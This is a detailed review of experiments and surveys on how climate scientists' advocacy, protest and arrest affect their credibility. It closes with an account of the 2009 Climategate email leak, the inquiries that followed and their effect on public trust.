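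The team's conference abstract has a bolder title, *A little bit of activism increases trust in climate scientists* (2026). But the professor engaged in advocacy rather than activism, as most researchers use the words, because he wrote an article and did not campaign. Readers also rated only him, and the researchers acknowledge in their paper that they cannot link his credibility to that of scientists in general.

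Scientists can also depart from neutrality by expressing feelings. Van Eck and van der Meer (2025), in *Narratives of hope and concern?*, showed 882 Americans a blog post by a fictional Professor Wilson. One group read that he was confident society could limit the dangers, another read that he was "extremely scared", and a third read a version without emotional language. Half of each group also read a story about his children's school closing in a heatwave, and the other half read statistics about heatwaves.

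On a seven-point scale, average credibility was 5.02 for the hopeful professor, 5.01 for the frightened one and 4.86 for the neutral one. These differences could be due to chance. Emotion did matter when the professor told the story about his family. Readers then rated him 5.18 if he was hopeful and 4.70 if he was neutral, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Van Eck and van der Meer conclude that scientists should show emotion when they tell personal stories and stay neutral when they present facts.

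The credibility scores give good support to only half of that advice. Among people who read the statistics, the hopeful, frightened and neutral professors did not differ significantly. The averages also imply that the neutral professor scored about 5.0 with statistics, so the unusual result may be his low score when he described his own family sweating through a heatwave and expressed no feeling about it, which readers may have found odd. The experiment tested displays of emotion, so it does not show how readers would have reacted if the frightened professor had demanded a carbon tax.

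Van Eck and van der Meer cite a less encouraging earlier study, in which scientists' reputations suffered when they presented policy conclusions as things that had to be done. Professor van Weel partly avoided such wording. He told readers to remove their tiles, but he also wrote "As a scientist, I believe" and admitted that the effect of climate policy is hard to calculate.

### The motives readers infer

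Beall and colleagues tried to explain their results through perceived motive, the reason an audience believes a scientist has for making a statement. They used participants' ratings of the six possible motives, each from 1 to 7, in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third.

A motive's contribution to the change in Wilson's credibility is the product of two numbers. The first is how much a proposal changed readers' belief that Wilson had that motive. The second is how much credibility changed with each extra point of that belief, holding the other motives constant. The solar rebates, for example, raised the belief that Wilson wanted to serve the public by 0.35 points. On the climate topic, each extra point of that belief went with 0.33 more points of credibility. The contribution was therefore 0.35 × 0.33, or about 0.11 points.

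| Perceived motive | Solar rebates: change in motive | Contribution to credibility | Compulsory flu shots: change in motive | Contribution to credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To serve the public | +0.35 | +0.11 | −0.37 | −0.15 |
| To persuade people to act | +0.60 | +0.06 | +0.50 | +0.06 |
| To give impartial information | +0.14 | +0.02 | −0.68 | −0.06 |
| His evaluation of the evidence | +0.12 | +0.04 | −0.13 | −0.03 |
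| Personal promotion | −0.19 | +0.02 | +0.31 | −0.03 |
| His political views | +0.29 | 0.00 | +0.54 | 0.00 |

For the solar rebates, the contributions add up to 0.25 points of the total 0.29-point gain. For the flu shots, they add up to −0.21 points, a little over half of the 0.38-point loss. Something else must explain the rest. For instance, readers might have disliked being told to get a flu shot without thinking any worse of Wilson's reasons.

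Both proposals made readers more likely to think that Wilson wanted to persuade them, and this raised his credibility slightly. Across the four topics, this belief was linked either to higher credibility or to no difference, which contradicts the assumption that people resent persuasion. Readers who saw the flu-shot proposal also suspected political motives more, but this suspicion had no separate link with credibility on any topic. The belief that Wilson was serving the public had the strongest link with credibility on three of the four topics, and the flu-shot proposal weakened that belief.

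The analysis cannot show that the motives caused the credibility ratings, because the researchers randomly assigned the articles but not the motives. They also measured each motive with only one question.

Rabinovich, Morton and Birney came closer to a causal test by shaping participants' beliefs about whether scientists aim to inform or persuade, then giving each participant either an informative or a persuasive message. According to Beall and colleagues' summary, trust rose when the message matched the aim participants expected and fell when it did not.

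This suggests that an audience used to hearing scientists recommend policies will punish them less for it. It also suggests that a scientist who promises neutrality and then slips in a recommendation takes the greatest risk, which supports both Pielke's warning about stealth advocates and Schmidt's advice to state one's values. Opponents of advocacy can use the same result to argue that if most people expect scientists only to inform, they will punish the first scientists who recommend policies, even if they do not punish later ones.

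Scientists who use neutral language may still not seem neutral. Beall and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought a scientist wanted to persuade them even when he had only reported recent findings about climate change, although this impression was stronger when he advocated. A climate scientist who only describes the temperature record can still seem to be pressing for action, because listeners know what the record implies for fuel bills and car use.

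### What one short text leaves out

Readers knew Dr Wilson only by his title and a few paragraphs, and gave him an average of 5.37 out of seven for wanting to serve the public. Americans have judged real climate scientists less favourably. *There is not one public* cites a 2016 report by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. In it, 23 percent of adults thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time, and 32 percent thought that the best available science did. The other respondents were not all hostile, since "most of the time" is a demanding standard. But an invented scientist may start with more goodwill than a real one, so a controversial proposal may damage his standing less.

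Beall and colleagues point out that people who join survey panels may also be friendlier to science than most. In the Dutch study, fewer than one in ten respondents rated the professor below three out of seven. Advocacy had little room to raise scores that were already so high, and the people most likely to take offence at a climate scientist's recommendations may be missing from the sample.

These experiments don't include opponents who respond to the scientist. A real scientist who calls for a carbon tax can expect opponents to attack the proposal, her research and her conduct, as Patrick Michaels did when he showed Congress only Hansen's fastest-warming scenario. These attacks may do more damage than the recommendation itself. Van Sebille and colleagues describe research by Shahzeen Attari and colleagues, who found that a scientist's credibility fell sharply when people learned that the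 scientist's own carbon footprint was high. In later work, Attari and colleagues found that a high footprint also reduced support for the policies the scientist recommended. An opponent could easily publicize the footprint of a scientist who flies to conferences, and would have less reason to do so if the scientist had recommended nothing. Beall and colleagues suggest testing advocacy alongside a counter-message, which would show how much of the risk comes from opponents' replies.

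Van Sebille and colleagues expect that any effect of a single text would be very small after weeks or years. They also think that steady advocacy by many climate scientists might raise credibility over time. Such advocacy could just as well lower credibility, and finding out would require following the same people for years. Detecting small effects also requires larger samples. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, registered in April 2026, will compare 20 kinds of message with one control group in a large American sample. The researchers wrote that there is currently little evidence on how to strengthen that trust.

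The advocacy in these experiments was also mild, consisting of Facebook posts, short opinion pieces and a website answer. Other researchers have separately tested stronger forms, such as attending a rally or being arrested. A 2026 review led by Samuel Finnerty found no consistent evidence that advocacy and activism strengthen or undermine credibility, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*.

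Scientists who keep their credibility may still have little influence. When Eos asked the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky about Kotcher's results, he said that whether a credible scientist's statement shifts people's attitudes was "a different question". The later experiments offer advocates little encouragement. In van Eck and van der Meer's study, readers found the blog post more intense when the professor was frightened, but they became no more worried about climate change and no more willing to act. In the Dutch study, people who read the advocating text felt no more strongly called to green their gardens overall. Among those whose gardens were mostly tiled, and who therefore had the most to change, the neutral text seemed to work slightly better, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

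## Experiments on scientists who protest or break the law

A scientist who joins a march or a blockade takes a more public stand than one who writes an article, so she might lose more credibility. Two recent American experiments seem to give conflicting results. In one, readers trusted a scientist about as much when he joined a protest as when he only endorsed it. In the other, readers thought slightly less of a scientist who went to rallies, and considerably less of one who had been arrested at a blockade. The experiments compared protesters with different kinds of scientist, which explains much of the conflict, but not all of it.

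### Joining a protest against oil drilling

Fabian Dablander, Maien Sachisthal and Adam Aron published their experiment in 2025 as *Out of the labs and into the streets*. It was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collected any data.

In an experiment in October 2024, American adults each read one of six versions of a newspaper-style article about a protest against offshore oil drilling, based on real protests in New York City the previous year. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade at which police arrested protesters. In some versions, only ordinary citizens protested. In others, a fictional environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, either endorsed the protest but stayed away or took part himself. The final sample of 2,856 people excluded those who did not finish or who failed a check on their reading.

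The researchers measured the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. If someone started out thinking the two hypotheses were equally likely, a Bayes factor of 38 would raise her probability for the favoured one to about 97 percent, while a Bayes factor of 1.85 would raise it to only 65 percent.

For trust in environmental scientists in general, the Bayes factor was 38 in favour of no effect, which is strong evidence that one scientist's protest did not immediately reduce trust in the rest of the field. For trust in Fraser himself, it was only 1.85 in favour of no difference between endorsing the protest and joining it. A large loss of trust from joining can still be ruled out, because any difference was towards more trust when he joined, and about 950 people read each version, enough to detect a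 loss of 0.2 standard deviations almost every time. But the researchers could ask about Fraser only if the article had mentioned him, and he backed the protest in every article that did. They therefore could not measure how far people would have trusted him if he had stayed out of it.

The researchers had also expected a scientist's involvement to help the protesters. They asked participants whether offshore drilling should expand and how much they supported the activists. They also told participants that ten of them would win 100 dollars and could give any share of it to a climate organisation. Fraser's involvement changed neither opinions about drilling nor donations, with Bayes factors of about 39 and 11 in favour of no effect. Nor did it clearly increase support for the activists. Participants supported the activists more when they held a march than when they held a blockade, and saw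 the march as much less radical. Fraser's involvement did not make the protest look more respectable, and participants found it most radical when he endorsed it without attending.

Some readers may have missed Fraser's role. Asked to summarise the article, only 29 percent of those who had read about him mentioned a scientist backing or joining the protest. Every version also included a paragraph on what scientists say about limiting warming, so even readers of the version without Fraser had some reason to connect science with the protest. Both problems make an effect harder to detect. The sample was also a more sympathetic audience than the American public, with 39 percent Democrats, against 28 percent nationally, and more than half holding a university degree. Republicans trusted Fraser less than Democrats did, but the researchers found no sign that protesting widened the gap.

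### Rallies and a blockade

Thürmer and colleagues ran two experiments in which each participant read about two environmental scientists, an activist and a non-activist, and rated both. They shuffled which scientist came first and which research topic each had, and showed each participant either two men or two women.

In the rally study, 491 Americans read statements that the scientists had supposedly written about themselves. The activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and appeared in a picture of a climate demonstration. The non-activist gave television interviews and wrote for the public as "a neutral expert". In the blockade study, 636 Americans read short descriptions without pictures. Police had recently arrested the activist, who was with a group trying to block railway wagons carrying fracked gas or single-use plastics. The non-activist taught, organised a lecture series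 and answered questions about climate change.

The table gives the main results. Credibility of findings and intention to act are scored from 0 to 10, and the other measures from 1 to 7. A higher hypocrisy score is worse.

| Study | Measure | Activist | Non-activist | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rally | Competence | 5.44 | 5.65 | 0.15 |
| Rally | Hypocrisy | 2.95 | 2.77 | 0.10 |
| Rally | Agreement with the statement | 5.35 | 5.43 | 0.05 |
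| Blockade | Expertise | 5.42 | 6.24 | 0.63 |
| Blockade | Credibility of findings | 6.71 | 8.15 | 0.54 |
| Blockade | Hypocrisy | 2.49 | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| Blockade | Trust in the field | 5.13 | 5.52 | 0.25 |
| Blockade | Intention to act | 6.31 | 6.99 | 0.23 |

The rally-goer's losses were small. A randomly chosen competence rating of the non-activist would be higher than one of the activist about 54 times in 100. Readers found the two equally moral and friendly, and the slight difference in agreement could easily be due to chance. Thürmer and colleagues describe the harms of activism as "small but reliable", which fits the rally study better than the blockade study. Readers found the arrested scientist's findings less credible, a medium-sized effect, but still rated them 6.71 out of 10, so they had not rejected the scientist.

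Capstick and colleagues argued that scientists who risk arrest show the public that they believe their own warnings, but readers in the blockade study thought the arrested scientist more hypocritical and rated the scientist's concern for the environment slightly lower, 5.96 against 6.19. However, half of the concern measure was about whether the scientist acts in the environment's best interests, so some readers may have accepted that the scientist was sincere but disliked the blockade.

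The losses in credibility were smaller among participants who trusted science, had greener habits or leaned to the left. Among participants who did not call themselves activists, the credibility of the findings fell from 7.79 for the teacher to 5.98 for the arrested scientist. Among self-described activists, it fell from 8.88 to 8.10. Scientists who protest therefore seem to lose the most credibility among people who do not already sympathise with them, whom they most need to persuade.

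The wording of the rally study makes its result harder to interpret. The activist not only attended rallies but also said "My research is closely aligned to my personal passions and my politics" and saw little divide between the two. Few marching scientists would put that on their web page, since it openly admits to the bias that Büntgen fears. The statement may have hurt participants' opinion of the activist more than the rallies did. Thürmer and colleagues suggest that scientists could protest as private citizens and keep their expert role separate. They did not test that advice, because neither of their activists tried to separate the roles.

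### Why the results differ

Fraser had already taken the protesters' side by endorsing them, so the drilling experiment measured only the additional effect of joining them. Thürmer and colleagues measured the full difference between teaching and being arrested. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the public rates a scientist who only teaches 8.0 out of 10, one who endorses a protest 6.8 and one who joins it 6.7. Comparing joining with endorsing would correctly show a loss of 0.1, and comparing joining with teaching would correctly show a loss of 1.3.

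An earlier experiment by Ronald Friedman of the University at Albany, in New York, supports this explanation. According to *Does climate activism undermine scientific credibility?* (Reynolds, 2024), 303 psychology students read an article, supposedly by an environmental scientist, warning that climate change would slow the wind and make heatwaves more dangerous. Each student then learned either that police had arrested him for civil disobedience against fossil fuel companies, that he did peaceful work such as raising money for climate causes, or that he only urged others to take drastic action. The students found his research about equally credible in all three cases.

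Thürmer and colleagues reused Friedman's description of the arrested scientist and his questions about credibility. Their readers gave the arrested scientist a rating of 6.71, similar to the 6.11 from Friedman's students. Only Thürmer's readers also rated a scientist who made no demands, whom they gave 8.15. Thürmer and colleagues describe Friedman's mildest scientist at one point as someone who just teaches, but later say that Friedman had no condition without activism. That scientist probably both taught and urged drastic action, which would make him an advocate.

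Friedman's experiment was also small, with about 100 students reading each ending, so it would have missed a loss of 0.2 standard deviations more than two-thirds of the time. The students were young and mostly left-leaning or moderate, and the scientist had a man's name. Friedman suspected that an arrested woman might fare worse, because people judge female scientists more critically. Thürmer and colleagues varied the scientist's sex in the rally study and report no sign that it changed the losses.

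The choice of comparison does not fully explain the results. The arrested scientist lost far more credibility than the rally-goer, although both took a side, which suggests that arrest itself reduces credibility. Yet Friedman's arrested scientist was no less credible than his fundraiser, and Fraser did not clearly lose trust by joining a blockade instead of endorsing one.

Another difference in method may explain part of this. Friedman and Dablander showed each person one scientist, whereas Thürmer's participants rated a teacher and a protester in turn. Someone who might rate the protester 7 on her own might rate her 6 after giving the teacher 8. Participants could also have guessed what the researchers were studying. Shuffling the order stops either scientist from benefiting by always coming first, but it doesn't remove the contrast. People seldom read about a protesting scientist alongside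 a carefully matched colleague who stayed in the classroom, so the medium-sized losses in the blockade study are probably larger than those a news story about an arrest would cause.

The disagreement about spillover, the effect of one scientist's protest on trust in other scientists, is harder to resolve. Dablander and colleagues compared people who read about a protest with and without Fraser, and his presence made no difference to how they rated environmental scientists in general. In Thürmer's blockade study, trust in the field fell by 0.25 standard deviations, almost half the loss in the credibility of the scientist's findings. But the two teams asked about different groups. Dablander's question covered all environmental scientists, about whom most people already have an opinion. Thürmer's covered, for example, scientists who study how consumer products affect greenhouse gas emissions.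 Few people have an opinion about such a narrow group, so participants may have judged it by the one member they had just read about. If so, a protester might affect trust in her closest colleagues without changing the standing of climate science as a whole.

The experiments also had different results on influence. Thürmer's participants were slightly less willing to save energy or buy sustainable products after reading about the arrested scientist than after reading about the teacher. Friedman's students were equally willing to act whichever ending they read. But those who read about the arrest were more convinced that slowing winds threatened human life, and those who read about any political activity by the scientist worried more about the effects on themselves. This gives some support to the idea that scientists' protests convey urgency, at least to sympathetic students. Dablander and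 colleagues did not ask about danger, and suggest that people change their sense of risk more easily than their view of a policy. In their study, 53 percent already opposed more drilling and 26 percent favoured it, which left less room for opposition to grow.

### The March for Science

Participants in these experiments read about invented scientists whom no politician or commentator had attacked. The March for Science on 22 April 2017 was a real event with the publicity that these experiments leave out. Pielke reports in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* that more than a million people attended rallies worldwide and more than 100 scientific organisations endorsed them.

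The political scientist Matthew Motta analysed surveys of Americans taken shortly before and after the march. Liberals' attitudes towards scientists had become more positive and conservatives' more negative. Attitudes towards scientific research did not polarise in the same way, so conservatives seem to have reacted to the marchers and not to their work. Averaging across all respondents could hide such a split, including in the Dutch garden experiment.

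Republicans in Dablander's study did not turn against Fraser for protesting, perhaps because Fraser's protest seemed less partisan than the march. The march's organisers called it political but not partisan. Pielke calls it, at best, "a form of stealth partisan advocacy", and cites a survey of marchers at three sites in which about 72 percent of the 110 scientists were Democrats and only one was a Republican. Conservatives may have seen the march as a protest against a Republican president, Donald Trump, by people who had voted against him. The article about Fraser concerned oil drilling and a local protest, which gave Republicans less reason to feel that scientists were against them.

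Motta's surveys are closer to real life than an experiment, but they are weaker evidence of cause. Every respondent lived through the same weeks, so other political news could have contributed to the change. The surveys were also taken too soon after the march to show whether the split lasted.

Americans may react more sharply than people elsewhere. Thürmer and colleagues point out that Americans who trust scientists are much more likely to want them involved in public life, while in other countries this link is weaker or even reversed. Dablander and colleagues cite a study of several countries in which activism raised scientists' credibility in some and lowered it in none.

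### Penalties at work

Employers and scientific societies can punish a protester even if the public doesn't mind. In December 2022 Rose Abramoff, an earth scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Tennessee, went on stage at a meeting of the American Geophysical Union in Chicago with Peter Kalmus, a climate scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They unfurled a banner urging colleagues to leave the lab for the streets. The society expelled them from the meeting and withdrew their research from its programme. Oak Ridge dismissed Abramoff the following month, as she described in the New York Times. The laboratory objected that she had pursued a personal activity on a work trip. Kalmus kept his job.

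Two people carried out the same protest and only one lost her job, so the penalty depended on the employer as well as the act. Neither Oak Ridge nor the society accused Abramoff of bad research. Protesting on a day off, without using the employer's money, would give a similar employer less of a pretext to fire a scientist, although an employer who dislikes the protest could look for another pretext.

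One well-known dismissal cannot show how often protest harms careers. Surveys suggest that fear of punishment is not the main reason most scientists stay away. *Actions speak louder than words* describes a survey of almost 2,000 British academics in which a majority cited lack of time, and many did not know what would be most useful. Some doubted that their university's administration would support them. Thürmer and colleagues cite another survey in which about 10 percent of scientists worried that protesting might conflict with their role.

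In a separate survey, a quarter of the IPCC authors who responded had attended demonstrations. These are scientists of high standing, and many probably have secure jobs, so their experience is a poor guide to the risk for someone on a two-year contract. The penalties protesters have faced also understate the risk, since scientists who expect the harshest treatment have the most reason not to protest. To measure the effect on careers, researchers would have to follow protesters and similar colleagues who did not protest through applications for jobs, grants and promotion.

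### What the 2026 review found

*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, June 2026) reviews this scattered research. It covers why scientists speak out or protest, what holds them back, and the consequences for the public and for the scientists themselves. It is a narrative review, in which researchers interpret studies without combining the numbers into one average.

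A review concluded that the effects of scientists' advocacy depend on the scientist, the audience, the form of advocacy and the political and social setting. According to Lancaster University, any effects in either direction tend to be modest. The review also reports that scientists worry about their careers and about seeming biased, but that long involvement can bring professional opportunities as well as difficulties.

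The rally study found modest effects, but the 0.63 drop in the arrested scientist's perceived expertise was larger. The conclusion that effects depend on context is easier to defend than to apply, because a scientist deciding whether to join a blockade needs to know which audiences will object and how strongly. The blockade study gives part of the answer, since the losses were greatest among people who distrusted science or leaned right.

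The reviewers know this research well because they produced some of it. Dablander and Sachisthal ran the drilling experiment, and Messling and van Eck wrote a reply to Büntgen that rejected neutrality. Finnerty had joined the activist network he studied. Their involvement does not make the review wrong, but the studies are open enough to interpretation that uninvolved researchers should also review them, preferably by combining the effect sizes.

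Finnerty and colleagues group the remaining research gaps as conceptual, methodological and empirical, and the protest experiments have all three. Researchers still disagree about which acts count as activism, which makes results hard to compare. Most participants read a single short text. Dablander and colleagues recommend using photographs or videos, recruiting more representative samples, and surveying the same people before and after real protests. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and Thürmer and colleagues want the work repeated in other countries.

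None of the protest experiments described here both covered the full range of conduct, from teaching to arrest, and showed each person only one scientist. A researcher could do both by randomly assigning each person to read about a scientist who teaches, endorses a protest, marches or is arrested. With enough readers in each group, the researcher could tell whether ratings start to fall when a scientist takes a side or only when she breaks the law.

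## The 2009 leaked emails and public trust

In November 2009, someone posted online more than 1,000 private emails they had copied from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, in England. In a few of them, climate scientists discussed withholding data and keeping papers they disliked out of an IPCC report. The press called the affair Climategate. Unlike scientists who march or block roads, these scientists had not chosen to make their messages public. The affair is a real-world test of spillover, because critics used the private conduct of a few scientists to attack the whole field.

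### What was taken

The unit had around 16 staff, most of them students or researchers on temporary posts, according to *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010). Its staff compiled one of the main records of land temperature since 1850 and estimated earlier temperatures from tree rings. The IPCC relied on both.

According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010), an anonymous message on a climate-sceptic blog announced the release on 17 November. The writer called climate science "too important to be kept under wraps" and described the files as a random selection. News outlets around the world reported the story on 20 November, just over two weeks before governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a climate agreement. The university resisted calls for the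 unit's director, Phil Jones, to resign, but he stepped aside during an inquiry.

Sir Muir Russell, who led that inquiry, doubted that the emails had been selected at random. His team counted 1,073 main emails, sent between March 1996 and November 2009, which together with the other released documents made up less than 0.3 percent of the files on the unit's backup server. The team presumed that someone had chosen them to support a point of view. It tried to search the rest of the server for comparison, but largely failed because of the volume of material and a continuing police investigation. The emails are therefore good evidence of what the scientists wrote on those occasions but not of how they usually behaved.

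Three men wrote 431 of the 1,073 emails: Jones; Keith Briffa, the unit's tree-ring specialist; and Michael Mann, an American climate scientist who worked with them.

### The "trick" and the "decline"

Trees add a ring each year, and in some places the ring's width and density depend partly on temperature. Researchers work out the statistical relationship between rings and thermometer readings from the same years, then use it to estimate temperatures from before people kept records. In some places the relationship breaks down after about 1960, when thermometer readings rise but the temperatures estimated from the rings fall. Researchers call this divergence. It does not affect all tree-ring records, and in 2010 nobody had fully explained it.

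In November 1999 Jones was preparing a graph of temperatures over the past 1,000 years for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report. He told colleagues that he had used "Mike's Nature trick", which meant adding thermometer readings to the end of each series. Mike was Mann, who had published a temperature reconstruction in Nature the year before. Jones added readings from 1981 onwards to most series, but he started in 1961 for Briffa's "to hide the decline", meaning the misleading fall in Briffa's tree-ring estimates. Someone who did not know this could easily think that scientists were hiding a fall in the world's temperature.

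Suppose, for example, that tree rings indicate a temperature 0.1°C above average in 1960 and 0.2°C below average in 1990, while thermometers show 0.3°C above average in 1990. If a scientist cuts off the tree-ring line at 1960 and continues it with thermometer readings, the line ends at the right temperature, but readers cannot see that the tree rings alone would have given a temperature 0.5°C lower.

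That omission matters little for judging how warm 1990 was, because thermometers are more reliable than trees. It matters more for comparing 1990 with the year 1000, which has no thermometer readings. If some trees failed to register warming after 1960, they might also have failed to register warmth in the Middle Ages. Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian critic of the unit, told the Russell inquiry that the trick was simply "the deletion of inconvenient data after 1960". Jones replied that "trick" meant the best way of dealing with something, and that he was right to leave out anomalous data if the aim was to show the most likely course of temperature.

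Russell and colleagues accepted that scientists may shorten a series or join two kinds of data. They found the 1999 graph misleading because neither the picture nor its caption made clear that Jones had done both. They also found that scientists had discussed divergence openly in journals, including in the unit's own papers, so a specialist could have known about the problem even though a minister or journalist looking at the cover could not. They were less critical of the IPCC's 2007 report, which discussed divergence and showed how uncertain the estimates were.

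### Information requests and unwelcome papers

Another of Robert Merton's norms of science was that researchers should share their findings so that others can use and check them. Jones once asked an enquirer, "Why should I make the data available to you", given that the enquirer's aim was to find something wrong with it. By Merton's standard, that aim was a good reason to share the data.

Jones also had legal duties under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, which from January 2005 gave people a general right to ask for information held by public bodies, including universities. The next month Jones told Mann that if two of their critics heard of the Act, "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone". In May 2008 he asked Mann to delete any emails he had exchanged with Briffa about the IPCC's 2007 report, and said others would do the same. That December he wrote that he had "deleted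 loads of emails" about two months earlier.

Russell and colleagues found "clear incitement" to delete emails. They found no evidence that anyone had tried to delete information already requested, but did find evidence that someone might have deleted emails to keep them from later requesters. The House of Commons committee reported that the Deputy Information Commissioner, whose office enforces the Freedom of Information Act, thought a breach might have occurred but that it was too late to prosecute. The committee called it unsatisfactory to leave unresolved whether there had been a breach.

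One early request shows what the unit's critics faced. In 2007 a man asked for a list of the weather stations used in a global temperature record, and for their data. The university directed him to public websites with the data. He replied that these were useless unless he knew which stations the unit had used. After he appealed, the university promised him the list, but took about six more months to send it.

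Until mid-2009 the university had logged only seven formal requests about the unit's work, and it granted four in full. Then about 60 arrived in five days that July. One still contained a template's instruction to insert "5 or so countries". Russell and colleagues concluded that the requests were part of an organised campaign, and that the unit had helped provoke it by being unhelpful earlier.

In *Filth and Fury*, Monbiot (2010) withdrew his earlier call for Jones to resign, partly because he thought critics had "provoked" Jones "beyond endurance". The dates only partly support this. Critics had been asking for the list of stations since 2002 and had also attacked the climate scientists Mann and Ben Santer. But Jones wrote about deleting the file more than four years before the flood of requests.

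Other emails concerned scientific journals. In 2003 the journal Climate Research published a paper by Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas, who argued that recent warmth was not unusual for the past 1,000 years. Jones told Mann that he would have nothing more to do with the journal until it got rid of "this troublesome editor". None of the paper's four reviewers had recommended rejection, but many climate scientists thought it badly flawed. Several of the journal's editors resigned, and its publisher admitted that the journal should have asked for revisions. Russell and colleagues therefore found the reaction understandable and saw no undue pressure. The publisher's admission supports Jones's view of the paper, but it does not settle whether a scientist should threaten to boycott a journal to get an editor removed.

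An email by Briffa shows how misleading a single message can be. As editor of another journal, he asked a reviewer for "a hard and if required an extensive case for rejecting" a paper. Critics took this as an attempt to suppress a result he disliked. Briffa gave the inquiry the rest of the correspondence. He already had one very critical review and had been waiting about a year for the second. The second was milder, and he invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

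The most damaging email of this kind was one Jones sent Mann in July 2004 about a paper by Ross McKitrick and Patrick Michaels, the climatologist who had attacked Hansen. McKitrick and Michaels argued that economic development around weather stations explained much of the warming measured on land, and that removing its influence would reduce the trend from 0.27°C to 0.11°C per decade. Jones and another scientist were leading the relevant chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report, and he wrote that the two of them would keep such papers out, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is!"

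The paper did not appear in the first two drafts. The final report cited it and explained why the chapter team disagreed with it. Jones told the inquiry that he had written the email on the spur of the moment, that the lower trend would conflict with ocean and satellite records, and that the whole team had decided what to include. Brian Hoskins, who had helped check how the team handled reviewers' comments, confirmed that Jones was one voice among many. Russell and colleagues rejected the allegation that Jones had improperly excluded the paper. Their evidence is more reassuring about the IPCC's process than about Jones's intentions, since he had written, before anyone drafted the chapter, that he would exclude the paper.

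### What the inquiries found

Several bodies investigated after the leak. The House of Commons committee reported in March 2010, after one hearing with witnesses. Lord Oxburgh's panel, which the university had commissioned to assess the unit's science, reported in April. Vergano reported in *Probe clears scientists in 'Climategate'* that Pennsylvania State University had cleared Mann of improprieties. In July, Russell's team published the most detailed account of the emails.

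The Muir Russell review's main conclusion was that the scientists' "rigour and honesty as scientists are not in doubt". It found no behaviour that might undermine the IPCC's conclusions. It also found "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness", and blamed the university's managers as well as the scientists. Beament (2010), in *Climategate scientists' honesty not in doubt, says review*, reported the findings on both honesty and openness, but the headline mentioned only honesty.

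According to the University of East Anglia's *The Independent Climate Change Email Review* (2010), the review team tested the allegation that the university's Climatic Research Unit had withheld or manipulated temperature data to create a warming trend. The team downloaded station records from two public archives, averaged them over a global grid and compared the results with the unit's own record. The results agreed very well, whether they used adjusted or unadjusted readings. The unit could not have withheld the data, since anyone could download it, and faking the trend would have required collusion with several independent organisations. The team published example code for the analysis in October.

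The test did not cover the tree-ring work, and Russell's team offered no opinion on whether the unit's science was right. The team based its findings about honesty on documents, submissions and interviews. It interviewed the unit's scientists, other university staff and two IPCC review editors, but not the critics, arguing that only people who faced possible findings against them needed a hearing. It did consider the critics' written submissions. The House of Commons committee had recommended public interviews wherever possible, but the team held its interviews in private.

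Montford, in *Climategate Inquiries*, argued that all three British inquiries were hurried, had unclear terms of reference and did too little to ensure that their panels were independent. He also objected that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had let the unit suggest papers for the Oxburgh panel to examine. The Global Warming Policy Foundation, a group that campaigns against mainstream climate policy, published his report. The foundation had as clear a stake in the outcome as the university did, but some of his objections are fair. They matter most for findings about what Jones or Briffa had intended, and least for the temperature record, which Russell's team checked with public data.

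### What happened to trust

Russell and colleagues wrote that the leak had reduced global confidence in climate science, but they did not survey the public. *American opinion cools on global warming* (2010) reported a survey of 1,001 American adults that researchers at Yale and George Mason universities ran between 23 December 2009 and 3 January 2010. The share who thought global warming was happening had fallen by 14 points since autumn 2008, to 57 percent. Trust in scientists had also fallen.

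Maibach, Witte and Wilson (2011), in *"Climategate" Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists*, cite the levels of trust at the time of that survey. Subtracting the announced changes gives the levels for 2008:

| Trusted as a source of information about global warming | Autumn 2008 | Turn of 2009–10 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 82% | 74% | −8 |
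| Television weather reporters | 66% | 56% | −10 |
| Mainstream news media | 47% | 36% | −11 |

Trust in weather reporters and news organisations, who had not written the emails, fell slightly more than trust in scientists, so the decline probably had a broader cause. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directed the Yale project, pointed to rising unemployment, frustration with the government in Washington and a bitter debate over health care, as well as the emails. The emails might still have contributed to all three falls if people who came to doubt global warming also came to doubt everyone who had told them about it.

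In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues analysed surveys from 2008 and 2010 and concluded that the emails had significantly reduced both trust in scientists and belief in global warming. Most of the loss of trust was among political conservatives and strongly individualistic people, who tend to put personal freedom ahead of collective rules. Americans overall still trusted scientists more than any other source of information on global warming. The researchers also considered other causes of the general decline, including the economy, the new president and Congress, shrinking news coverage of climate change and unusual winter weather. Maibach and other colleagues separately estimated that about 13 percent of American adults had lost both trust and belief.

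Jon Krosnick's research group at Stanford reached a more reassuring conclusion. Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists* reports that 72 percent of Americans had at least moderate trust in what scientists said about the environment in 2006, and 74 percent did in 2020. When the group asked about the emails in June 2010, about a third of Americans remembered hearing something about them, but 71 percent of those could recall no details. Only 9 percent of Americans said the emails showed that climate scientists should not be trusted.

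### Why the surveys disagree

The estimates of 13 percent and 9 percent both suggest that roughly one American adult in ten held the emails against climate scientists. The researchers disagree mainly about whether that changed public opinion as a whole, and the answer depends on what they asked.

People can lose some trust in scientists without moving from one survey category to another. Suppose 74 of 100 people trust scientists, and 13 of the 100 then say a scandal lowered their trust. If ten of those 13 already distrusted scientists, the number who trust them falls by at most three, to 71. The losses were concentrated among conservatives and individualists, many of whom probably trusted scientists less to begin with, so a sizeable reported loss could leave the overall figure almost unchanged. Anyone who moved from high to moderate trust would also still count in Stanford's category of "at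 least moderate" trust.

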